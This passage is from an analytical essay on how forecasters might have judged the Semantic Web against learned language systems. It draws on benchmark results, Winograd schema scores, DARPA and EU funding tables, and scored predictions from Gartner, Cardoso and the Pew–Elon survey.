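LUBM helped engineers improve their software, and by 2010 several suppliers had reported loading more than a billion of its triples. But one program generated all the triples, which followed a single ontology and contained no contradictions. Hogan had described a crawl of the real web with about one inconsistency for every 13 documents. A perfect LUBM score showed that a system could reason quickly over clean data, but it was little evidence that the system could handle tasks such as finding a therapist for Lucy's mother.

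A series of contests that began in 2004, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, addressed the problem of incompatible ontologies. Each system receives two ontologies and proposes which of their terms correspond. The organisers compare the proposals with a reference list that experts have prepared or checked. Precision is the share of proposals that are on the list, recall is the share of the list that the system found, and the usual overall score is

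F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a system proposes 1,000 matches and 900 of them are on a list of 1,500, its precision is 0.9, its recall 0.6 and its score 0.72.

One regular task was to match an ontology of mouse anatomy with one of human anatomy, each with about 3,000 terms. In 2010 the best system scored about 0.88. Matching only terms with identical names scored about 0.77, because anatomists had already agreed on much of their vocabulary, which an insurer and a clinic might not have done.

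In one 2007 track, the organisers also checked whether matches between two Dutch library vocabularies were good enough to reclassify books automatically. This was a practical task for a real library, but such tests remained the exception.

Another annual contest, the Semantic Web Challenge, began in 2003 and rewarded complete applications that combined data from different owners. Judges chose the winners, and the entries did different things, so there was no common score to show progress from year to year. If the organisers had set one task, such as finding and booking a suitable clinic from live websites, the weak results would probably have been embarrassing, but they would also have shown everybody, including the field's own researchers, how far away the goal was.

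### Reasoning and agents by 2010

The Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, which began in 2005, was the nearest thing to a direct contest over reasoning. A system reads a short text and a claim and decides whether the claim follows. Guessing gets about 50% right. Johan Bos and Katja Markert translated both into logic and had a theorem prover look for a proof. Out of 800 pairs, it found proofs for 30, and 23 of those were right. The prover was fairly reliable when it found a proof, but it usually lacked the background knowledge to find one. In 2006 the best entry, from the company LCC, reached 75% after training on a large collection of examples gathered automatically from text.

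This somewhat broadened the case for learning, since the task required more than transcribing or translating. But 75% is not impressive when guessing gives 50%, and many of the pairs could be judged from simple clues such as shared words. Project Halo's chemistry exam required longer chains of reasoning, but all three competitors used hand-written knowledge, so the exam did not compare the two approaches.

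A forecaster in 2010 could therefore say with confidence that learning from examples worked better for speech and for much of translation. The benchmark scores alone could not show that it would also produce agents. Speech and translation came with large numbers of finished examples, as Halevy and colleagues had pointed out, but nobody had a comparable record of agents searching the web and booking appointments. Learning from examples did eventually produce agents, but predicting this in 2010 depended on an argument about language: a system that could read ordinary pages would need far less help from publishers.

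Advocates of the Semantic Web could fairly say that no test had shown learning systems to be better at planning or at combining facts from many sites. But no test had shown their own systems to be better at these tasks either, nearly ten years after they promised the agents.

### A test of common sense

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that seemed to favour explicit knowledge. It used Winograd schemas, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two and contain an ambiguous pronoun. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

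Most people find this easy because they know how objects fit into containers. A program that only counts which words occur together should have trouble, because the two sentences are almost identical but have opposite answers. Levesque, with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, presented the test as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a program can do well by evading questions. The test is named after Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair of sentences in 1972.

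The only formal contest took place in New York in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000 for 90% accuracy. The first round had 60 pronoun questions from ordinary prose, on which guessing would score about 45%. The best score was 58%, after a correction for a formatting problem in the questions. Nobody qualified for the second round, which was to use the schemas themselves. The first-place entry, by Quan Liu and colleagues, combined word vectors with facts from hand-built knowledge bases.

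Language models soon did much better. To answer a schema, a program can replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and pick the sentence to which the model assigns a higher probability. The later results in the table come from a standard set of 273 schemas, on which guessing scores 50% and people score about 92%.

| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Best contest entry (60 different questions) | 58% |
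| 2018 | A group of 14 language models at Google | 64% |
| February 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2, without training on the task | 71% |
| May 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronouns | 72% |
| Late 2019 | RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, trained on about 40,000 similar problems | 90% |

The test was less resistant to word associations than Levesque had hoped. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that in 37 of the 273 schemas, one answer was more closely associated with the nearby words. Google's 14 models scored 84% on those and 61% on the rest. Some schemas were also on the web, where models could learn them, but that probably mattered less, at least for GPT-2. Its developers found eight schemas that overlapped with its training text, and only one of them was in a passage that gave away the answer.

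Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, who trained the system that scored 90%, wrote a harder collection called WinoGrande and removed problems that a program could solve from word associations. Their best model, RoBERTa, scored 79% on it, while people scored 94%. RoBERTa had therefore learned something that carried over to new problems, but the 90% score overstated how close it was to human common sense. It had also needed thousands of problems that paid workers wrote for the purpose, so it had not learned only from existing text.

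In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern, Marcus and two colleagues accepted that language models had beaten the test but denied that the models had acquired common sense. It is fair to object that advocates of explicit knowledge chose the test and then discounted the result, but they had a good reason to discount it. A test of single sentences could show that a model usually knew which object was too big, but not whether it could use that knowledge over the many steps of a real task.

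A forecaster who saw the 58% score in 2016 had no strong reason to expect 90% within about three years. Only one contest had taken place, so there was no trend to extend. But the low score didn't support hand-written knowledge either, because the top system used some of it and still got about two in five questions wrong.

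## Where the research money went, and what it signalled

DARPA ran the early tests of speech recognition and translation, but it also paid people to write knowledge by hand, so its budgets show how one well-informed funder divided its money. Its main Semantic Web programme was DAML, the DARPA Agent Markup Language, which Hendler designed and first managed. In February 2000 DARPA proposed a language for annotating web pages, and tools for using it, so that software agents could find and understand sources of information. The language became one of OWL's two direct ancestors.

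DAML began in August 2000 and was due to end in 2003, but DARPA extended it through 2005. DAML (2002), a presentation by the programme's staff, gives the number of research teams as 18 in June 2002, and a later DAML presentation gives it as 23.

TIDES, another DARPA programme in the same budget project, relied on statistical methods. It aimed to translate, search and summarise foreign-language material. DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2001), part of the agency's yearly budget request, describes its key techniques for translation as "statistically based corpus analysis tools", which extracted grammar and vocabulary from text. EARS, a programme to transcribe speech, followed in 2002, and GALE later built on both. The table gives budgets in millions of dollars from the sheets for 2002, 2003, 2005 and 2007, and some of the figures are planned rather than actual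 spending.

| Fiscal year | DAML | TIDES, EARS and GALE |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 14.5 | 21.5 |
| 2002 | 14.7 | 22.1 |
| 2003 | 11.5 | 34.2 |
| 2004 | 8.9 | 43.5 |
| 2005 | 10.5 | 45.9 |
| 2006 | 0 | 42.9 |
| 2007 | 0 | 60.1 |

From 2001 to 2005, DARPA budgeted about $60 million for DAML and about $167 million for the language programmes. The 2003 figure for DAML leaves out $7.75 million planned for a related set of tools, and the language figures for the last two years include a small programme for reading captured documents.

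DARPA had a military reason to spend more on language, so the table can't be read simply as its judgement of two rival methods. In February 2002 the agency planned to spend $22.1 million on TIDES, EARS and their successors in 2003, and a year later the figure had risen to $34.2 million. A DARPA manager explained in 2002 that the armed forces faced new threats and growing volumes of foreign speech and text, with fewer people to deal with them. An ontology could not translate an Arabic broadcast, so DARPA would have needed these programmes whatever it thought of the Semantic Web.

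The comparison also depends on which programmes count. DARPA also funded Rapid Knowledge Formation, which tried to let specialists write axioms without a knowledge engineer. It shared a budget line of $16.3 million in 2001 with a programme on information retrieval. Adding that line to DAML puts the hand-built side ahead of TIDES for the year, and adding DARPA's $15.0 million for spoken dialogue to TIDES reverses the order again. The 2002 plan called for 25 specialists to each enter 50,000 axioms a month, whereas Cyc's staff had averaged roughly 800 per person.

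The programmes' goals were more revealing than their budgets. EARS aimed to cut the word error rate from about 50% to between 5% and 10%. Olive (2006), a DARPA presentation on GALE, put the accuracy of translation from text at 55% and set a target of 95% within five years. In GALE's final year, Speech Technology's *BBN Works to Improve Rapid Foreign Language Processing* reported that the contractor BBN hoped to reach 90%, so both the progress and the shortfall were easy to see. DAML's plans for 2002 included putting more than 1.5 million statements on the web and installing a search tool on the US intelligence agencies' network. Its teams could meet these goals even if no agent ever completed a task like Lucy's.

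### What Europe spent

There seems to be no official total for European spending on the Semantic Web, partly because many projects also covered other subjects. The best account of the early years is *The Semantic Web: from Concept to Percept*, by Ding, Fensel and Stork, who worked for the European Commission. In 2001 the Commission opened a funding line for "Semantic Web Technologies". This and two related lines drew nearly 100 proposals and led to 17 new projects. These projects and some relevant earlier ones received well over €45 million from the EU, which usually paid about half of a project's costs. Ding and colleagues estimated that the field as a whole received between €100 million and €150 million under the Fifth Framework Programme, the EU's research programme for 1998 to 2002.

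For the EU's Sixth Framework Programme, which ran from 2002 to 2006, DAML's *Framework Programme 6 (FP6)* (2003) gives a minimum of €55 million for "semantic-based knowledge systems" in the first call for proposals. In March 2006, a member of a W3C mailing list gave a far larger figure, writing that the EU had allocated €3.8 billion to "Knowledge Technologies" (see the reply by Sowa, 2006). That figure is not a usable estimate for the Semantic Web. It is more than a fifth of the programme's entire €17.5 billion and about 70 times the minimum for the first call. It probably came from the programme's budget for all information technology, which was close to that amount.

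Individual grants were much smaller. CORDIS's *Knowledge Web* describes a network of 18 participants that began in 2004 with about €7 million to help move ontologies from universities into industry. Lotico's *EU Semantic Web related research projects*, a list maintained by enthusiasts, gives an EU contribution of €10.1 million for DIP, a project on Semantic Web services. On-To-Knowledge was one of the cheapest projects, with an EU contribution of €1.3 million on the same list, but it had one of the most lasting results because it developed OIL, OWL's other direct ancestor.

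The Commission also supported statistical methods. The Sixth Framework Programme helped pay for TC-STAR, a speech translation project, and EuroMatrix, which supported the development of Moses, a free statistical translation program that researchers used widely.

The Commission's reasons for funding the Semantic Web were sensible. Ding and colleagues described the same trap that Norvig did. They doubted that commercial interest alone would overcome it and thought public money could support the technology until it no longer needed help. Forster (2006), a Commission director, stressed in the presentation *EC Semantic Web Research* that knowledge was expensive to capture, manage and map.

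A subsidy for this reason shows that officials expected the technology to be valuable, but also that too few customers were paying for it. European grants mostly paid universities and companies to develop tools and methods, which gave an ordinary clinic no reason to start annotating before others did. In the clinic model, annotation paid for itself once 20% of clinics took part. In a country with 100,000 clinics, a government could have reached that point by covering the $200 annual cost for 20,000 of them, a total of $4 million a year. This subsidy would also have failed if the agents were too weak to use what the clinics published, but it would have revealed that weakness sooner.

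### Theseus and Quaero

France and Germany nearly ran an experiment comparing the two approaches. According to Science|Business' *Germany gets EU go ahead for Internet project* (2007), the two governments agreed in April 2005 to work towards a joint technology policy, which led to Quaero, a project to develop new search technology. President Jacques Chirac presented it as Europe's answer to Google and Yahoo. In December 2006 Germany left to start its own project, Theseus, which focused on "semantic technologies" that would recognise the meaning of content and put it in context.

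| | Theseus (Germany) | Quaero (France) |
|---|---|---|
| State aid | €120 million | €99 million |
| Period | 2007–2012 | 2008–2013 |
| Emphasis | Ontologies and semantic search, with several trial applications | Recognising and translating speech, text, images and music |
| Results | A language for describing business services, prototype search for medical images, tools for digital libraries | Speech and translation systems, and labelled collections for testing them |

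DW's *Competition for Google?* (2007) reported that Theseus's partners were to add about €90 million. Economics minister Michael Glos said new ways of finding information on the internet were strategically important and would help Germany and Europe compete.

Neither Quaero nor Theseus produced a serious competitor to Google, but that is a fairer test of Quaero. When Germany left Quaero, a spokesman for the German economics ministry said Theseus would support research instead of building a search engine, according to DW's *Taking on Google* (2006). He would not explain the split. One German search researcher suspected a quarrel between the companies involved, so the two countries may not have been choosing between methods.

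The projects also overlapped. Theseus used machine learning in some of its work, and German groups from Aachen and Karlsruhe that specialised in statistical speech recognition and translation took part in Quaero. Since nobody gave the projects a common task, their results cannot show which approach achieved more for the money. Quaero's speech and translation work was closer to the methods that later succeeded, but many other laboratories were doing similar work by then.

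In July 2007, Fernando Pereira, then at the University of Pennsylvania and later a co-author of "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", criticised Theseus on the blog Earning My Turns. "Calling some technology 'semantic' doesn't make it so," he wrote, since every search engine tries to work out what content means. The hard part is doing this accurately and efficiently, and he thought progress depended on research advances nobody could schedule. He warned that putting about 1,000 person-years into one project would create false expectations, and that without reform much of the money would become "institutional welfare payments" to universities and corporations.

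Pereira mistook Theseus for an EU project, as a reader pointed out, but was right to expect no breakthrough in search. The argument was mainly about large, centrally planned projects and would have applied equally to Quaero, but it underrated what such projects could achieve. DARPA had planned TIDES and GALE from the top, and both depended on regular tests. Germany's Verbmobil, also a large government project, gave the clearest early evidence for statistical translation. The reader suggested Verbmobil as a better comparison for Theseus. The comparison is awkward for both sides, because it shows that a government plan could produce important results and that the German government had paid for evidence in favour of statistical methods seven years before it funded Theseus.

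### Start-ups and what their buyers kept

Private investors had their own reasons to be interested in the Semantic Web. Three of the best-known start-ups found buyers between 2008 and 2010.

| Company | Product | Buyer | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerset | A search engine that analysed the sentences in Wikipedia | Microsoft, 2008 | Staff and technology went into Bing, Microsoft's search engine |
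| Radar Networks | Twine, a service for collecting and sharing information, which stored it as triples | Evri, 2010 | Evri closed Twine within months |
| Metaweb | Freebase | Google, 2010 | The data and staff helped to create the Knowledge Graph |

Investors had put about $57 million into Metaweb, nearly as much as DAML's five-year total. But Metaweb didn't depend on publishers annotating their own pages. Powerset was even further from the 2001 plan, since it applied its hand-built grammar to ordinary sentences. Radar Networks had the technology closest to the Semantic Web, and was the only one of the three whose product disappeared.

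By the end of 2010 a forecaster could therefore see that large search companies would pay for structured facts and for engineers who could analyse language. There was much less evidence of a market for reasoners on the open web. Three purchases are a small sample, though, and a buyer may close a good product because it doesn't fit the rest of the business.

The large companies' spending on statistical methods is harder to establish. Google reported spending about $2.1 billion on research and development in 2007, while Theseus had about €210 million for its whole life. Much of Google's spending paid for ordinary engineering, and the company did not publish how much went to statistical methods. But Google relied heavily on these methods and could pay for its research from advertising, without waiting for a government to renew a grant.

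### Why the totals were a weak signal

Funding often follows expectations that are already public. The Commission explicitly based its 2001 funding line on Berners-Lee's vision. A forecaster who already knew that the inventor of the Web was promoting the plan with the W3C's support learned little more from officials finding it promising. Many of the same people and arguments were behind the W3C's support, DARPA's money and the Commission's money, so it would have been a mistake to count them as three separate endorsements.

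Grants can also create the activity that forecasters then measure. In February 2006 KMi, a research institute at Britain's Open University, announced its largest combined award from a single funding programme, for six European projects (KMi 2006). Such projects hire researchers, who publish papers, hold workshops and train students. The International Semantic Web Conference drew over 600 people a year on average from the mid-2000s, most of the research community was European, and publications on "semantic web services" peaked in 2008. The Sixth Framework Programme had funded work on these services, so part of that peak was probably a delayed result of grants and weak evidence of whether clinics or insurers wanted the services.

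Even the successes that the Commission named were hard to interpret. In the presentation *The EU Semantic Technologies ecosystem*, Commission official Bertolo (2010) highlighted GoodRelations, a vocabulary for products and services that appeared in about 650,000 documents and was used by the American retailer Best Buy. This was real adoption, but of simple descriptions that helped shops in search results. Bertolo also praised a reasoning platform that had drawn inferences over 100 billion triples, which measured only capacity, and an ontology editor with more than 2,000 downloads, a tiny number for a tool meant to make ontologies cheap enough for wide use.

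Funders also backed both approaches, sometimes through the same contractor. BBN coordinated DAML's research teams and had been working on statistical speech recognition since the 1980s. Speech Technology's *DARPA Awards BBN Technologies $16 Million in Defense Funding* reported BBN's award for the second year of GALE alone, which was more than any yearly figure for DAML in the table. A forecaster who looked only at DAML's grants, or only at GALE's, would have found an enthusiastic funder.

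Sowa wanted funders to support a much wider range of approaches. The 2006 message compared the Semantic Web to Future System, an IBM project of the 1970s that had cost billions of dollars and crowded out its alternatives. Of a hundred independent projects, Sowa would have based perhaps two or three on Semantic Web technology. This was good advice for an agency that could not tell which method would win, and DARPA was already following part of it.

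### Whether the end of DAML was more informative

DAML ended in early 2006, and few if any large US programmes for basic Semantic Web research followed. Many American researchers moved into applications such as healthcare data, or into neighbouring fields. Europe kept funding the subject through the Seventh Framework Programme, which ran until 2013.

The end of DAML's funding meant little. By June 2002 DARPA had already extended the program's budget, but only through 2005. DAML's staff regarded OWL as a success, and in February 2004 DARPA announced in a press release that a web language it had funded had become an international standard. An agency that pays for new technology until others adopt it would have stopped at about that point anyway.

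DAML's lack of a successor was more informative. DARPA had planned GALE, the successor to EARS, as early as February 2002, when EARS was just starting. DAML's staff had discussed possible follow-on programmes, but the budget request of February 2005 contained none. It reduced DAML's funding to zero from 2006 and moved the rest of its parent project into one for sensors and target identification. DARPA still supported other work on reasoning. The same request listed $149.8 million for 2005 under "cognitive computing", whose largest project combined learning and reasoning.

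Europe's decision to continue funding was weaker evidence than it looks. *EU Research* (Dean, 2003), an American view of the European system, described the system's four-year planning horizon and commercial focus. Funding planned that far ahead is slow to change after bad news, and European officials had industrial aims that DARPA did not share.

Bayes' theorem shows how much these events should have changed a forecast. For each event, a forecaster estimates how likely it was if the hand-built method was going to produce agents like Lucy's, and how likely it was if not. The forecaster then multiplies the prior odds that the method would produce such agents by the ratio of the first estimate to the second. The percentages here are illustrative guesses.

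| Event | Chance if the method was going to work | Chance if it was not | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAML ended roughly on schedule | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| DARPA funded no direct successor | 30% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Europe continued its funding | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |

Together these multiply the odds by 0.6, which would move a forecaster from 50% to about 38%. The divergence between the US and Europe was therefore more useful than the totals, which were likely to be large whether or not the method worked. But nearly all of the divergence's value as evidence came from one line missing from a budget request, and a forecaster who thought DARPA had simply moved on to newer subjects would have changed the estimate even less. Norvig's count of RDF and OWL files, available by May 2006, was much stronger evidence about whether publishers were joining in.

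## What forecasters predicted, and how they scored

Some people published explicit forecasts about the Semantic Web, which show what they expected more directly than budgets and file counts do. Few forecasters gave a deadline, and fewer still defined success.

### Berners-Lee's predictions

Berners-Lee made one of the earliest predictions in *Weaving the Web*, a 1999 book that Anderson and Rainie quote in their 2010 survey report. He wrote that once a semantic web emerged, machines talking to machines would handle the daily mechanisms of trade, bureaucracy and people's lives, and the "'intelligent agents' people have touted for ages will finally materialize". The prediction has no date and depends on a condition, so if agents had still not appeared after 50 years, he could have replied that the Semantic Web had not emerged yet.

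The *Scientific American* article came slightly closer to setting a deadline, as it promised significant new functionality "in the near future". Five years is a fair reading of that phrase, and in 2006 Berners-Lee conceded in a paper he co-wrote that the idea was largely unrealised. He was right that agents would eventually do this kind of work, but his timing was wrong. They took more than 20 years to arrive, and they mostly read ordinary web pages. Lenat's predictions about Cyc were no more accurate, but they included dates and numbers, so outsiders could see when they failed.

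### What 627 practitioners said about their own plans

In 2007 InformationWeek's *Semantic Web Visions* listed, among the findings of a survey of over 600 academic and industry researchers, that mainstream adoption was "still five to ten years away". Cardoso (2007) gave that estimate in the abstract of the survey paper, *The Semantic Web Vision*, but it was not a survey finding, because none of the 14 questions was about when adoption would become mainstream.

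Cardoso, a computer scientist at the University of Madeira, collected 627 survey responses between 12 December 2006 and 26 January 2007. The only question about the future was when respondents' own organisations would put ontology-based systems into production.

| When the organisation expected to have a system | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Now | 25.4% |
| In 6 months | 20.9% |
| In 12 months | 13.7% |
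| In 18 months | 3.7% |
| In 24 months | 8.2% |
| No plans | 27.9% |

Cardoso concluded that 70% of people working on the Semantic Web were committed to systems that would go into production in less than two years. That figure includes the quarter whose organisations were already developing or installing them. The survey's answer choices stopped at 24 months, so a respondent who expected to need five years could not answer accurately.

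Cardoso found respondents through about 40 personal invitations and posts to mailing lists and discussion groups, including the W3C's Semantic Web list and others on AI, databases and the programming language Lisp. A clinic's office manager was unlikely to read any of these lists. Two thirds of the respondents worked only in academia. Even if all of the roughly 450 respondents with a system or a plan were right about their own organisations, that would have been a tiny number on a web of tens of millions of sites.

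Nobody can score those plans without following up with the organisations. Cardoso's own estimate was that mainstream adoption would come between about 2012 and 2017. That was reasonable if adoption means simple annotations, which more than a third of pages had by 2017, but wrong if it means agents that reason over ontologies. Cardoso leaned towards the looser meaning in the conclusions, arguing that the Semantic Web did not need complex ontologies and could share data with RDF alone.

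### Gartner's three claims

Gartner, which sells technology research and advice, made more precise forecasts in May 2007. Herman (2007), who led the W3C's work on the Semantic Web, quoted three of them in *Semantic Web Adoption*, a talk in Beijing. Herman explained that Gartner used "semantic hypertext" to mean simple markup such as RDFa and microformats, which are conventions for labelling things like addresses inside a page.

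| Gartner's claim | Deadline | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of public websites use some semantic hypertext | 2012 | 5.65% in August 2012 | Wrong by a factor of 14 |
| 15% of public websites use more extensive ontologies to create semantic databases | 2012 | No direct count, but almost certainly far below 15% | Wrong |
| The majority of web pages have some semantic hypertext | 2017 | 38.9% in November 2017, and about half by 2020 | Wrong, but only by a few years |

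The 2012 figure comes from Bizer's (2012) announcement of the results of a crawl of more than 3 billion pages on over 40 million sites. About 1.7 million of the 2.29 million sites with any markup used microformats, the simplest kind, which are not RDF.

The share of sites with markup depends heavily on which sites a crawler visits. A year later, Bizer (2014) found markup on 13% of sites, but that crawl covered only 12.8 million sites, and the number with markup had fallen to 1.7 million. Even 13% is far below Gartner's forecast of 80%.

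For the ontology claim to be true, about 6 million of the sites in the 2012 crawl would have needed extensive ontologies. A crawl of ordinary pages can miss a separate database of triples, so the low markup figure alone doesn't disprove the claim. But the linked data cloud contained only about 200 datasets in 2010. Even if there had been 1,000 times as many, each belonging to a different site, they would have covered only 200,000 sites, or half a percent of the number in the crawl. Companies also used ontologies internally. When Gartner placed "Ontologies and Graphs" in its "trough of disillusionment" in August 2020, Wallace (2020), an ontology consultant, replied on a W3C mailing list that many large clients were "quietly productive" with the technology. That may well be true, but Gartner's forecast was about public websites.

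The page forecast for 2017 was much better, although much of the markup was of little use to an agent. Primpeli reported that 80% of the sites using JSON-LD in 2017 used it to describe their search function, and only 0.1% to describe offers, such as a product at a given price.

Gartner's 80% forecast fails even with a very broad definition of markup. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of structured data formats* (2026) includes Open Graph tags, which set the title and picture that social networks show when somebody shares a link. It found structured data on 44.9% of websites in January 2018 and 78.7% in April 2026. W3Techs surveys a different set of sites from the crawls, but its figure was still just short of 80% fourteen years after the deadline.

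The forecast of 80% by 2012 should have raised doubts in 2007, because if 1% of sites had markup that year, the share would have had to grow 2.4-fold every year. Between 2010 and 2017 the share of pages with markup grew only about 1.3-fold a year, even though search engines rewarded publishers for adding it during most of that time.

Gartner later defended such predictions in a presentation to clients (Gartner 2022), saying that the point of a prediction "is not to be right!" but to provoke thinking, and that predictions about the distant future were less likely to come true. Clients may find such predictions useful for planning, but that is a poor reason to treat a figure like 80% as evidence. It is also unclear whether Gartner's analysts held this view in 2007.

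### The Pew and Elon survey

The largest survey came from the Pew Research Center and Elon University. Between 2 December 2009 and 11 January 2010, Anderson and Rainie asked 895 people to choose the more likely of two statements about the Semantic Web in 2020. In the pessimistic statement, Berners-Lee's Semantic Web would have fallen short of its creators' hopes, and ordinary users would have seen little change. In the optimistic one, he and his allies would have achieved it "to a significant degree", and it would clearly have made a difference to average users.

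Anderson and Rainie give results for everyone and for 371 longtime participants. The last column, for everybody else, follows from the other two.

| Choice | All 895 | 371 longtime participants | Other 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls short | 47% | 52% | About 43% |
| Achieved | 41% | 38% | About 43% |
| No answer | 12% | 10% | About 13% |

The sceptics' whole lead came from the longtime participants, while the others split evenly. This is weak evidence that experience improved judgement, because the gap is fairly small and the respondents were not a random sample. They volunteered after an invitation by email, Twitter or Facebook, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. They were also specialists in the internet generally, and only 9% described themselves mainly as technology developers or administrators and 15% as research scientists.

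Anderson and Rainie warned participants that some of the choices might be impossible to make, and hoped this would lead people to explain their answers. Many respondents wrote that both outcomes were partly likely, or that neither matched what they expected. Elon University's *The 2010 Survey* (2010) describes the numbers as less important than the written answers, though it publishes only some of those answers.

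A more serious problem was that each statement combined a claim about the Semantic Web with a claim about what users would notice, so several plausible outcomes matched neither statement.

| Possible outcome in 2020 | Matching statement |
|---|---|
| The Semantic Web works, and users notice | Achieved |
| The Semantic Web falls short, and users notice little change | Falls short |
| The Semantic Web works, but users do not notice | None |
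| The Semantic Web falls short, but other methods do the same job and users notice | None |

The technology investor Esther Dyson expected something like the third outcome. She wrote, "Yes, but we won't call it that," and added that no one would notice. Nobody could vote for the fourth outcome, in which the goal is achieved by another method.

In 2020 the pessimistic statement was closer to the truth. About half of web pages had annotations, which improved search listings, but no agent could use them to do what Lucy's agent did. Learned systems could not yet do it either, so "achieved by other means" would have been premature, though it was by far the best guide to the years that followed.

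### The respondents who expected another method

A few respondents suggested an option that the survey had left out. César Córcoles, a professor at the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, expected a more informal semantic web that got its meaning from "data mining and other statistical techniques". Hal Eisen, a software engineering manager at the search company Ask.com, wrote that AI would "certainly accomplish many if not all of the goals of the semantic web". Eisen thought the Semantic Web was the wrong mechanism because it relied on too many false assumptions about the information people would supply.

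Axel Bruns, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, expected people to keep producing descriptions in many incompatible forms and increasingly powerful tools to interpret them. Bruns called this a victory for Google's "brute processing power" over Yahoo's "orderly ontologies". Bernie Hogan of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had compared FOAF with the social networks, thought the Semantic Web would help categorise data but would not make the web much more intelligible to its users. Hogan expected machine learning to make a difference.

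Two others expected software to need less help from publishers. Ismael Peña-López of the Open University of Catalonia argued that more data and computing power might work better than metadata. Cameron Lewis, a program manager at Arizona's health department, predicted that software would read a text and work out its meaning, so publishers would no longer have to code the context. Lewis pointed out that 30 years earlier machines could barely recognise simple words in varied texts, while by then a games console with a camera costing under $50 could correct someone's yoga posture.

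None of them foresaw how useful it would be to train a network to predict the next word, and Lewis's date of 2020 was a few years too early. Among 895 respondents, someone will describe almost any plausible future, and the correct predictions are easy to pick out afterwards. Elon University published only some of the answers, so they don't show how large this minority was. Lewis and Peña-López still deserve more credit than lucky guessers, because their reasons were sound and rested on trends that anyone could have checked.

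Other respondents were sceptical for reasons that would have misled them about later AI, including the transformer, which appeared seven years after the survey. Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft Research called the Semantic Web the latest in "a long line of futile AI endeavors" and did not expect to see it by 2030 either. Chris Dede, who studied learning technologies at Harvard, had seen little progress on the underlying AI problems in decades and did not expect breakthroughs in the next decade. Jim Warren, a longtime technology activist, doubted that software would get far in automatically extracting meaning from information.

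Eisen and Grudin both doubted the Semantic Web, so a scorer who looks only at the multiple-choice question would probably treat them alike. But Eisen's reasoning led towards the language models of the 2020s, while Grudin's led away from them. Someone planning a research programme in 2010 would have learned far more from the explanations than from the percentages.

Larry Press, an information systems professor in California, also gave a good reason, observing that successful applications such as text search usually need no extra work from the people who enter the data. Authors add links because they help them and their readers, and Google benefits as a by-product. Halevy and colleagues had made much the same argument the year before. Press was less sure what would follow, and thought an organisation that added the meaning centrally might still create a web of data.

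### Scoring forecasts without probabilities

Forecasters who give probabilities can use the Brier score, which is

(probability given − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Gartner's claim about 80% of websites would score 0.81 if its analysts had been 90% sure of it, but only 0.30 if they had been 55% sure. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. As Herman quotes them, the claims include no probabilities, so we can't tell whether Gartner was badly overconfident or thought the outcome only slightly more likely than not.

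Gartner expected adoption much too soon. Its forecast for websites in 2012 was about 74 percentage points too high. Its longer-range forecast, for pages in 2017, was closer but still at least 11 points too high.

The Pew and Elon vote shares are not probabilities. Of the people who chose a statement, about 47% picked success, which would give a Brier score of 0.22 if treated as a probability, slightly better than a coin toss. But if every respondent had given the Semantic Web a 45% chance, none would have picked success, and if every respondent had given it a 55% chance, all of them would have. One correct choice between two options is also weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since half of all guessers would get it right.

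Larry Masinter, a scientist at Adobe who sat on a W3C advisory group, wrote that the Semantic Web was a direction for development and not something people could achieve. That is a reasonable way to run a standards project, but it cannot be scored as a forecast because no result could count against it. Alex Halavais, who studied social computing at Quinnipiac University, predicted that by 2020 its promoters "will change their definitions and declare victory". He was half right. Researchers did move on to linked data and knowledge graphs, but in 2026 two of the people who wrote the original article still admitted that its agents were out of reach.

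### Where the forecasts went wrong

The clearest error was to ask about a method instead of a task. Gartner forecast the spread of markup, Cardoso's question was about ontology-based systems, and Anderson and Rainie's was about Berners-Lee's Semantic Web. A better question for 2010 would have been whether, by a given year, a program could book an appointment at a clinic that had made no special preparations for it. A separate question could then cover the method. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 30% chance of such agents by 2020, and a 20% chance that they would rely on hand-written descriptions if they appeared. The chance of both is

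0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

A combined question makes this forecaster look like a firm sceptic and hides the 24% chance they gave to agents arriving by another method. The evidence for this error is strong, because the question's wording shows it and respondents complained about it at the time. It is less certain that a better question would have produced better forecasts, since Grudin and Dede would probably have been pessimistic about the task as well.

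Another weakness of the forecasts was that they drew on surveys of people with a stake in the technology, though there is only moderate evidence that this distorted them. Cardoso recruited heavily among people who already worked with ontologies. A W3C group ran a smaller survey in January 2007, which Herman reported in Beijing. It drew about 50 responses, and most named missing skills as the biggest obstacle. People who have already decided that a technology is worth learning would naturally give that answer. A clinic owner would more likely have wondered what annotation was for, which was closer to Norvig's objections.

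A stake in the Semantic Web does not fully explain the overoptimism. Gartner sold advice about new technologies but had no special commitment to the Semantic Web, and its forecast for 2012 was the most overoptimistic of all. The newer participants in the Pew and Elon survey had no obvious stake either, and they split evenly. Cardoso's respondents were the right people to ask about their own organisations' plans, but it was a mistake to treat those plans as a forecast for the web.

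Some advocates also treated finished standards and tools as signs of adoption. Hendler's *SemTech2006 keynote* (2006) traced the field's progress through W3C recommendations, working groups and funded research to early government adoption, commercial tools and open-source software. Herman began with the "really stable set of specifications" available since 2004 and the many tools people could now use. These are signs of supply, and they are weak evidence of whether publishers or patients want the result.

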